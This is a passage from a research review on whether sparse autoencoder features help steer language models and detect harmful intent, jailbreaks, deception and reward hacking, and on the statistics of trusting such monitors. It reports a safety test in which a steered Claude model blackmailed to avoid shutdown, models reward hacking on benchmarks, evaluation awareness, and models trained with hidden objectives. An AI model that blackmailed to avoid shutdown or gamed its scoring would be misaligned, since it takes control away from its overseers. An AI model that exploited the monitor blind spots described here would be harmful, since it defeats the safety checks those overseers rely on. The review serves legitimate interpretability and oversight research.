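SAE features did worse than a simple difference between averages, which the researchers computed from 144 labelled examples per concept. Steering with a single direction is probably not the problem, since a direction trained for steering (third row) did over three times as well as the SAE features. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

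One objection is that the concepts were automated labels of SAE features. If a label was wrong, its feature would push the model towards something else and score badly, while the other methods learned from examples of what the label described. The comparison would then underrate the feature's direction, but it would still be a realistic test for a developer who has only the label to go by. Choosing features with labelled examples instead did not improve the average score, which was 0.157.

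Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that better labels improve steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that fired on posts with a given tag. After filtering for features likely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features scored about as well in Gemma 2 9B as LoRA had in AxBench. They nearly matched prompting on how well the answer included the concept, but trailed it on the overall score.

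The comparison with LoRA is indirect, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts. The forum topics were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is less useful in production than in research. Both studies also test whether steering can make a model mention a topic, which may be a poor predictor of whether it can make a model honest.

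### Why a well-labelled feature may steer poorly

If labels were a good guide to steering, SAEs with better labels would also steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's labels by how well a language model could use them to predict when features fire, and scored its steering with the AxBench method. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. In about 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better.

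The researchers then selected the features that, when strengthened, most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among the features chosen this way, the correlation between labels and steering disappeared. These results compare whole SAEs, so they do not measure how well a single feature's label predicts its effect. But they suggest that a developer who wants to change behaviour should choose features by their effects.

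Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 illustrates how a label can mislead. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features for "green" fired. Both fired on similar text, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. (These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE.)

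The two features had different effects because they fed different later features. The ineffective one mainly fed features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, while the other fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the researchers asked for green's numerical code instead, suppressing the feature that had seemed ineffective changed the answer to the code for blue. This showed that it affected a different behaviour from the one first tested.

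The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer to a given question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and guessing would score 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the text that activated each feature most strongly. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355. The connections helped, but prediction remained poor, and ten groups is a small sample.

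Anthropic found a similar difference in a safety test, when it steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with several features related to desperation. In the test scenario, the model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one of the features made it blackmail anyone. That feature was connected to features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it. An auditor who tried one of the others first might have concluded that desperation did not influence the model's behaviour.

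### Redundancy

Developers usually suppress a feature hoping to show that the behaviour is gone. As with ablation, this fails when another feature can also produce the behaviour, even if the suppressed feature is known to induce it. Suppose either of two features can make a model misbehave, and harmful training strengthens only the second. Strengthening the first would make an ordinary model misbehave, but suppressing it would not stop the harmfully trained model from misbehaving.

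Vetter and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it after the models were trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. Other features did better. Strengthening a Llama feature for the model's claims about its role as an assistant cut the rate of misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 23 to under 2 per cent. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses linear directions instead of SAE features, also treats suppression as needing a separate test. Its steering experiments cover only cases where the behaviour is initially absent, so they can show only whether steering induces it.

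Redundant features can also overlap only partly in their effects. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in a pattern that matched the effects of any single feature. A developer who suppressed the toxic persona feature and then tested only for illegal advice could miss the false answers that remained.

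Failed suppressions are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic suppressed directions one at a time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If suppressing a direction did not increase misbehaviour, that direction may still have helped restrain the model, because others could have compensated for its loss. Suppressing related directions together would test this, but it also risks more damage to the model's other abilities.

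Developers can sometimes fine-tune a misaligned model instead of steering it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers to the 44 questions fell to 0.1 per cent. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level even after further training.

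## Do detectors built on features beat simpler ones?

A feature that works poorly for steering a model may still be a good detector, because a detector only has to indicate whether a concept is present. But a developer who wants to detect deception or misuse can also train a probe on the model's activations, which doesn't require an SAE. Training an SAE for this purpose makes sense only if its features detect the concept better than a probe does, or do something else a probe cannot.

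### How the comparison works

Researchers compare SAE-based detectors with a raw probe, which reads the model's activation directly, on the same labelled examples. The simplest SAE detector uses one feature, such as the one whose average strength differs most between examples with and without the concept. A sparse probe uses a handful of such features and learns a weight for each. A probe can also use all the feature strengths, or the activation the SAE reconstructs from them.

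The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random example with the concept a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so a detector with a high AUROC could still raise many false alarms for each true one.

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and they may contain less. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first is 10 or −10 depending on the subject of the text, and the second is 0.5 for harmful requests and −0.5 for harmless ones. If harm is unrelated to subject and all these values are equally common, an SAE that reconstructs only the first entry captures 99.75 per cent of the variance (100/100.25). But a detector built on its output could do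 no better than guessing whether a request is harmful, while a probe on the raw activations could be perfect.

SAE detectors might still do better in practice. A raw probe has thousands of weights, and training may fit them to any difference between the two groups of examples, such as punctuation. A sparse probe on a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong. Researchers therefore hoped that SAE detectors would do best on data unlike the training examples. A safety monitor most needs to work on such data, because attackers will also try attacks it wasn't trained on.

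### Google DeepMind's test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They counted a request as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

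Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) to some of the harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so a detector could not rely on alarming vocabulary. The 3,850 examples in the harder test came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

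The raw probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the harder test. No single feature fully separated even the training examples. Sparse probes with about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar data but distinctly worse on the harder test, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction. These scored only 0.002 lower than the raw probe on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the harder test, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly there. Starting from 0.999, a drop of 0.048 means the detector puts about 1 pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of 1 in 1,000.

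The raw probe was so close to perfect that the SAE detectors could at best have tied with it, so a harder task might have given them a better chance. The researchers had also used SAE features to find and remove misleading cues from the dataset, which probably helped the raw probe. They published the work as an informal post because they did not think it suited a paper. But they had invested heavily in SAEs and had reason to hope for a better result.

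The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the comments on the post that this test was only one reason. SAEs had also done poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge, researchers had found problems such as absorption and low sensitivity, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

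### Is this a fair test of an SAE?

In the same discussion, Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, objected that sparse probes do not test whether an SAE breaks activations down well. He thought they might not generalise much better than ordinary probes even with a perfect dictionary. For example, if harmful intent depended on 50 concepts, a probe limited to 20 features would miss most of them. Marks thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

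Marks was responding to the DeepMind team's argument that a complete and clear breakdown into concepts should have done better. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that the large gap meant the SAE had not found the right concepts. Harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. Either way, he argued, a method that developers want to use for safety should work on a task like this one. The team is less confident in the post itself, where they say they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a raw probe on unfamiliar data.

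Marks is right about the sparse probes, but his objection does not apply to the probe on the SAE's reconstruction. That probe could use any combination of features, but it still lost accuracy on the harder test, so the loss came from the SAE itself.

Results on artificial data also suggest that SAEs are part of the problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a workshop paper, tested SAEs on activations built from 16,384 known directions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies among them. Every concept was a single direction, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, yet SAE features were still poor detectors of the directions they matched best. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, because the researchers assume that real dictionaries are also too small for the models they describe. The paper does not settle whether a perfect dictionary would beat a probe on raw activations, since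 none of the SAEs was close to perfect.

### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison on Gemma 2 9B, with the main parts repeated on Llama 3.1 8B. The 113 datasets included tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and basketball players. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It is not fully independent of the DeepMind study, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

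The researchers simulated a practitioner choosing a tool. For each dataset, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations, picked the best using validation examples, and measured its AUROC on separate test examples. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added as options. This procedure prevents the common mistake of trying many SAE probes, reporting whichever does best on the test data, and crediting the SAE with what may be luck.

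| Condition | What the researchers did | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Picked for 14 of 113 datasets; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent of examples contained the concept | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Corrupted up to half of the training labels | No average gain |
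| Unfamiliar data | Changed the language, names or style of 8 datasets | Usually worse than a raw probe |

For wrong labels and unfamiliar data, performance on the validation examples would not have predicted test performance well, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with one raw probe. The result for unfamiliar data comes from only eight datasets, but it agrees with DeepMind's.

In one of these datasets, the task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", and one feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task raised the SAE probe's score on French by only 0.024, so the main problem was that the relevant feature was too narrow, like the features that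 miss paraphrases.

All these detectors read only the last token, which may put SAEs at a disadvantage. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological misuse when they used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Max-pooling makes more sense for features than for raw activations, because each feature is supposed to represent one thing. If two tokens have raw activations (3,−1) and (−1,3), max-pooling gives (3,3), which matches neither token.

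Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with raw-activation probes on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes max-pooled across all tokens beat last-token raw probes on 19.6 per cent of the datasets, compared with 2.2 per cent for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the researchers added an attention probe, which uses the raw activations of all tokens and learns how much weight to give each, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. A result in favour of SAEs is therefore hard to interpret unless the raw probe also had access to the whole text.

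### Results in favour of SAEs

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared ways of monitoring a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations, except on sentiment when there were few training examples. They recommend SAE probes when a developer has plenty of training data but cannot spare extra computation each time the monitor runs.

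When some extra computation is acceptable, Tillman and Mossing prefer to add a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and apply a raw probe to the activations that follow. This prompted probe needed fewer examples and generalised better. When they trained on one kind of text and tested on another, SAE probes did worse than ordinary raw probes in two of four cases, relative to each probe's performance on familiar data. They compared the SAE probe mainly with raw probes on the last token, not with an attention probe. The SAE probe saved computation at run time, but only after a large amount had gone into training the SAE on about 144 billion tokens.

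In their 2025 conference paper *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues also report that SAE features beat raw activations and word counts on safety classification. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the raw-activation probes in that comparison used activations from only one token.

The best practical result for SAE detectors comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers could train detectors only on invented messages, but the detectors had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. The detectors classified every token using activations from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

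SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than raw probes or attention probes did, and lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real data. They reached an F1 score of 96 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for prompting the same small model, and Rakuten put them into use.

However, a still smaller model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them at finding at least half of each item. SAE probes also lost to raw probes when the researchers trained and tested on invented English messages alone. They did not report how well the English-only detectors worked on real messages, which would be a more useful comparison for most developers. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because the change from invented to real data was larger, the dictionary was smaller, the detectors judged single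 tokens, and the small model was weak in Japanese. It ran further experiments that varied the amount of training data, the share of wrong labels and the size of the change in data, but left a full explanation to future research.

Goodfire also sells interpretability tools and benefits from showing that they work, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, the company did report the cases in which SAEs did worse.

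A raw probe's success on unfamiliar data can also be partly luck. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied whether a model recognises questions it cannot answer from the text it has. The researchers trained raw probes on ten different selections of the same training data, and accuracy on other datasets varied widely between selections. A developer who trains one raw probe and tests it on familiar data could therefore be overconfident about how it will do on other data. A feature depends much less on the labelled examples, because the SAE has already fixed what makes it fire, and some features in the study generalised well.

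### The comparison in 2026

Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight ways of detecting jailbreaks on six datasets and four models. Raw probes beat SAE probes on every model:

| Model | Raw probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

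These results point in the same direction as earlier work, but the gaps on the three smaller models are far larger than DeepMind's. The Llama 3.1 8B score is worse than guessing, at below 0.5. An SAE that only lost information should do no worse than guessing on average, so something else was probably wrong, such as a cue that predicted the opposite label in the test data or an SAE that did not suit the model. The benchmark is a single-author preprint, and the size of its gaps can't be assumed to be typical.

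Rahman argues that, as in the two-entry example above, the gap arises because the SAE discards directions that vary little but separate safe from unsafe prompts. He recommends using a raw probe to flag prompts and SAE features to explain the flags. In his tests, 98 per cent of harmful prompts had at least one feature with a safety-related label among their ten strongest. That is encouraging, but we would also need to know the percentage for harmless prompts. The features may also describe the prompt without showing what the probe responded to.

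Raw probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests both SAEs and raw probes on such combinations. In one artificial example, the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3. SAEs fail to recover the concepts in the new pair, and raw probes can fail too when a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries. Sparse coding, an older method that searches for the best few directions separately for each activation, recovers them. This could matter for a monitor trained on examples of deception and examples of computer code but never on the two together, although the example does not show how often real probes fail this way.

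Other researchers have worked on better collections of safety features. In *Safe-SAIL*, a peer-reviewed paper in the Findings of ACL, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) released 1,758 labelled features for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. The features cover pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. The study was not designed to compare them with raw probes.

The work gives some idea of how such features would behave as alarms. Three features responded to the addresses of pornographic websites, usually in line with the model's own classification. But they barely fired for onlyfans.com, which the model classified as adult content with high confidence. Weng and colleagues also acknowledge that their collection does not cover deception or self-replication, which would be more relevant to many decisions about releasing a model.

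Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what people wanted. It reports that three leading open models did this in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers subtracted the average activation on honest code examples from the average on cheating ones to get a direction associated with cheating. They then built activation probes to detect the behaviour. According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that another AI missed when it read the model's written reasoning.

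Goodfire had already deployed SAE features for Rakuten, so it had an obvious reason to use them for reward hacking if they were the best tool. It chose probes instead, which fits the broader pattern but is not a measured comparison. Researchers could describe reward hacking and write examples of it, so they did not need an SAE to find the concept.

To check what the direction meant, the researchers looked at which internet passages activated it most. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Researchers label SAE features the same way, so SAEs are not the only method that yields directions people can describe.

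### Finding what nobody has labelled

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a position paper accepted at ICML 2026, offers an explanation for the mixed record. In detection and steering, a researcher starts with a concept and uses the method to detect or steer it. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes readers click on a headline, and uses the method to find the concept. The answer might be a familiar idea like "surprise", but the researcher did not know in advance that it was the one that mattered, so a probe could not have found it.

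Google DeepMind's team reached much the same view. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described SAEs as "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but said that researchers who already know what to study should build a dataset for it. The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and tries more complicated ones only when those fail. It also regrets spending months improving reconstruction scores, from which it learned little about whether SAEs were useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but says they do worse than simple methods when the concept is known.

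In DeepMind's harmful-intent study, a feature helped researchers find a flaw in their data. The feature was one of those that best separated harmful from harmless requests, but it seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well on this data by learning that questions are safe, and would then have missed harmful requests phrased as questions. The researchers were not sure they would have noticed the problem with raw probes alone.

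Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. But they could have found this without an SAE, because a raw probe run over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

SAEs still have some advantage because features can list separately the cues that a raw probe may mix into one score. Researchers can also use an SAE from a different model to look for misleading cues, because those cues are in the data. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical text and often did not match the official labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and rejected about a quarter of the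 labels. On the sentences with rejected labels, the feature was more accurate than a raw probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. Researchers could still find many of the same errors with a raw probe.

SAEs may be good at discovery without being the best tool for it. The evidence consists mostly of individual successes like these, and nobody has compared SAEs with other ways of generating hypotheses on anything close to 113 datasets. One participant in the discussion of DeepMind's post doubted that SAEs were better at discovery than methods that need no access to a model's activations. Marks himself noted that searching the training data by meaning had worked well in the hidden-objective audit.

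Discovery and detection can also be successive steps. Once a feature has suggested a concern, a developer can collect examples of it and train a probe on raw activations to detect it. This works except when nobody can collect suitable examples. Marks thinks those cases account for more of the value of interpretability than unexpected discoveries do. One is the problem SHIFT was meant to address, in which either of two aims would lead a model to give the same answers whenever people can check them.

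Another participant doubted that this would happen often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Evaluation awareness may be one case where it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that realistic data for this problem is very hard to create, partly because models can recognise text written by other models. It also notes that researchers still got a useful direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

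## What evidence should a decision require before relying on a feature?

A developer who uses an SAE feature or a probe as a detector has to decide what to do when it fires and what to conclude when it doesn't. Both decisions depend on how often the detector errs, how common the problem is and how serious a mistake would be. The same feature can therefore be reliable enough for one decision but not for another.

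### One alarm, two uses

Suppose a developer runs a deception feature over a million transcripts, and 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. The feature fires on 90 per cent of the deceptive transcripts and 1 per cent of the others. It catches 90 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are correct.

The feature may be good enough for triage. Reviewers can read about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million and still see 90 per cent of the deceptive ones. But shutting down an AI agent every time the feature fired would stop about 111 honest agents for each deceptive one.

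For even half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. If a feature never fires on n honest transcripts, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 11,000 would therefore take about 33,000 honest transcripts without a single alarm, all from the kind of traffic the monitor will face.

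### What silence is worth

The calculation changes when a developer wants to treat silence as evidence that a model has no hidden problem. Let p be the chance of a problem before the test, m the chance that the detector misses it, and a the chance of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a problem after silence is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − a))

With p at 10 per cent and a at 1 per cent, the result depends heavily on the miss rate:

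| Chance of missing the problem | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.2% |

A developer who believed the miss rate was 5 per cent when it was really 40 per cent would underestimate the remaining risk nearly eightfold. The false-alarm rate has little effect here. With a miss rate of 40 per cent, raising it from 1 to 10 per cent increases the remaining risk only from 4.3 to 4.7 per cent. A feature that raises too many false alarms to trigger automatic action could therefore still provide useful evidence when silent, and much more than a feature that almost never raises a false alarm but often misses what it should detect.

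Running the detector on more transcripts helps only if it misses different cases for different reasons. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the dictionary has no suitable feature, the miss rate can't fall below 30 per cent however many transcripts the developer checks. Finding nothing therefore can't bring the chance of a problem below about 3.3 per cent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses reasoning of this kind to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. One of its four supporting claims is that the company's alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely. The strength of that claim depends on how often the assessment would miss a misaligned model, and one limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

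### Planted problems

Nobody can directly measure the miss rate for an unknown kind of misbehaviour, because there are no examples to test the detector on. Researchers instead train models with deliberate flaws and see whether auditors find them. Another of the four claims in Anthropic's report rests on experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models. The company concludes from this experience that unknown severe misalignment is only "somewhat unlikely".

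A perfect record on planted flaws still leaves some doubt. If a detector finds the flaw in all 20 test models, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than about 14 per cent of such flaws. In the example above, a miss rate of 14 per cent would leave a 1.5 per cent chance of a problem. Lowering the limit to 5 per cent would require 59 successes in a row, and each test model has to be trained.

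These figures are also a fair guide to natural flaws only if planted flaws are as easy to find as natural ones. The model with a hidden objective, for example, was given that objective partly through training on invented documents about the biases of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that, in earlier work, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included those documents but failed with one trained on text without them. A success rate measured with the first SAE would greatly overstate the chance of finding a flaw that arose by accident, without such documents.

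### A certificate for reconstruction

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, June 2026) derives a mathematical guarantee for SAEs that does not depend on anyone's choice of planted flaws, but it covers a narrower property than most safety decisions need.

They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token, in bits. They then use this to bound the loss of the original model:

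L(original) ≤ L(SAE) + g + Δq

L(SAE) is the model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, using only a pool of features that were active on a separate calibration text. The gap g is the average difference in loss with and without the SAE. The term q is the share of new passages that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss on any passage, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. Because the researchers estimate these quantities from a sample, they add a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

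At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 passages, the three terms and the margin add up to 7.9 bits (6.2 + 0.9 + 0.05 + 0.75), so researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the original model's loss is below that. Testing the model directly would give a tighter bound of 5.5 bits, so the certificate is in effect a test of the SAE. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 17 bits. If the bound is higher than that, the SAE has lost too much for the certificate to be informative.

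In the table, the lowest possible bound is the bound that would remain with unlimited data. The last column uses a stricter version of the certificate, which accounts for every possible pool of the same size.

| Layer | Loss with SAE (bits) | Same top prediction as original | Lowest possible bound (bits) | Passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.3 | Never certifies |
| 8 | 15.1 | 0% | 25.2 | Never certifies |
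| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 19.3 | Never certifies |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.05 | Never certifies |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.5 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 47% | 10.7 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 7.8 | 50% | 10.5 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.2 | 10,000 |

Reconstructions at later layers are more accurate, and the remaining layers amplify their errors less. But even at layer 30, the model's top prediction changes a third of the time, so passing this test is only a minimal requirement. The pattern is not universal, since the layer made little difference to the basic certificate in GPT-2. Anthropic's SAE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the middle layer. We can't infer from the Llama results whether that SAE would pass, but they are a good reason to check.

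The test settings may have caused some of the failures. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per token for every SAE, although the one they used for Llama was designed for 192. At layer 30, the number of passages needed fell from about 774,000 with 16 features to about 1,000 with 128.

The guarantee also assumes that the test passages are independent samples from the same source as the text it is meant to cover. The researchers used 32-token passages of English web text. The certificate still held when they replaced 15 per cent of the tokens at random, but failed on completely random tokens. To get a guarantee for long agentic tasks, a developer would have to sample from those tasks, and could not sample from attacks that don't exist yet.

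Average loss is also a poor test of rare features. In one experiment at layer 30, researchers removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, about 13 per cent of the dictionary. About 89 per cent of passages then needed a missing feature, yet the loss rose by only 0.0001 bits. A developer who looked only at the loss would not have noticed that the features were gone. The certificate did fail, because it makes a worst-case assumption for any passage that needs a missing feature.

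Even a perfect certificate would leave the labels unchecked. Swapping the labels "deception" and "cooking" would change neither the SAE's reconstructions nor the bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificate does not cover what features mean or cause. Reconstruction became much worse when they randomly reassigned strengths to different features, but they note that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to this.

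### Explanations in sentences

Developers can check a label by comparing it with the output of another method. One such method, available since May 2026, is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from this description alone, whereas an SAE reconstructs it from a list of active features. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

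This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The descriptions often include invented details. For a passage about Korean history, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specifics, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that the company's researchers look for themes and try to corroborate findings with independent methods before fully trusting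 them.

Researchers can check claims about a passage by reading it, but they can't directly check whether the model suspected a test. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. Steering Claude Opus 4.6 towards a direction for being tested made signs of evaluation awareness more common, and steering it away made them less common. Making test prompts more realistic also generally reduced them. The signs were more common on tests than in real use. According to Anthropic, they appeared on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

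These results are better evidence for comparisons between tests than for the percentages themselves, because the researchers again sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript. On a blackmail test, they detected less awareness this way than the model openly expressed, apparently because its replies were thousands of tokens long.

They also gave the tool to an AI agent auditing a model with the hidden objective. The agent had no access to that model's training data, and the researchers had trained both the natural language autoencoder and an SAE on general text. The agent found the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but apparently none for the idea that connected them.

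The natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the flawed model, which had already learned from the invented documents. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage, so the comparison is still relevant. But a success rate of 12 to 15 per cent is much more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an auditor misses 85 per cent of problems and rarely raises a false alarm, a search that finds nothing lowers a 10 per cent chance of a problem only to about 9 per cent.

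### When do two methods count as two?

If a feature and a natural language autoencoder both indicate deception, their agreement is stronger evidence when they tend to make different mistakes. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, we could add a second detector with the same error rates as the first. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81 deceptive transcripts and about 100 honest ones, so 45 per cent of the transcripts flagged by both will be deceptive. If the second detector also flags half of the honest transcripts that the first one flags, both will flag about 5,000 honest transcripts, and fewer than 2 per cent of the transcripts flagged by both will be deceptive.

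The same applies when detectors find nothing. If two independent detectors each miss 40 per cent of problems and neither flags one, a 10 per cent chance of a problem falls to about 1.8 per cent. If they miss exactly the same problems, it falls only to about 4.3 per cent, the same as with one detector.

SAEs and natural language autoencoders have some different weaknesses. An SAE feature can have a bad label, while a natural language autoencoder's verbaliser can make something up. The verbaliser might also draw inferences that go beyond the activation, which an SAE's encoder has less capacity to do because its calculation is simple. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the verbaliser's descriptions, which is some reassurance that it was not inventing its themes.

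But both methods read the same activations, so both could respond to deception in a thriller and mislead an investigator in the same way. Both also learn by minimising squared reconstruction error, so they could easily miss the same rare concepts. Both are also limited by the layer they read. When the researchers trained natural language autoencoders on a later layer of the flawed model, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

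Better corroboration comes from outside the activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply itself, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. Checking the training data could have proved them wrong, which a second reading of the same activations might not have done.

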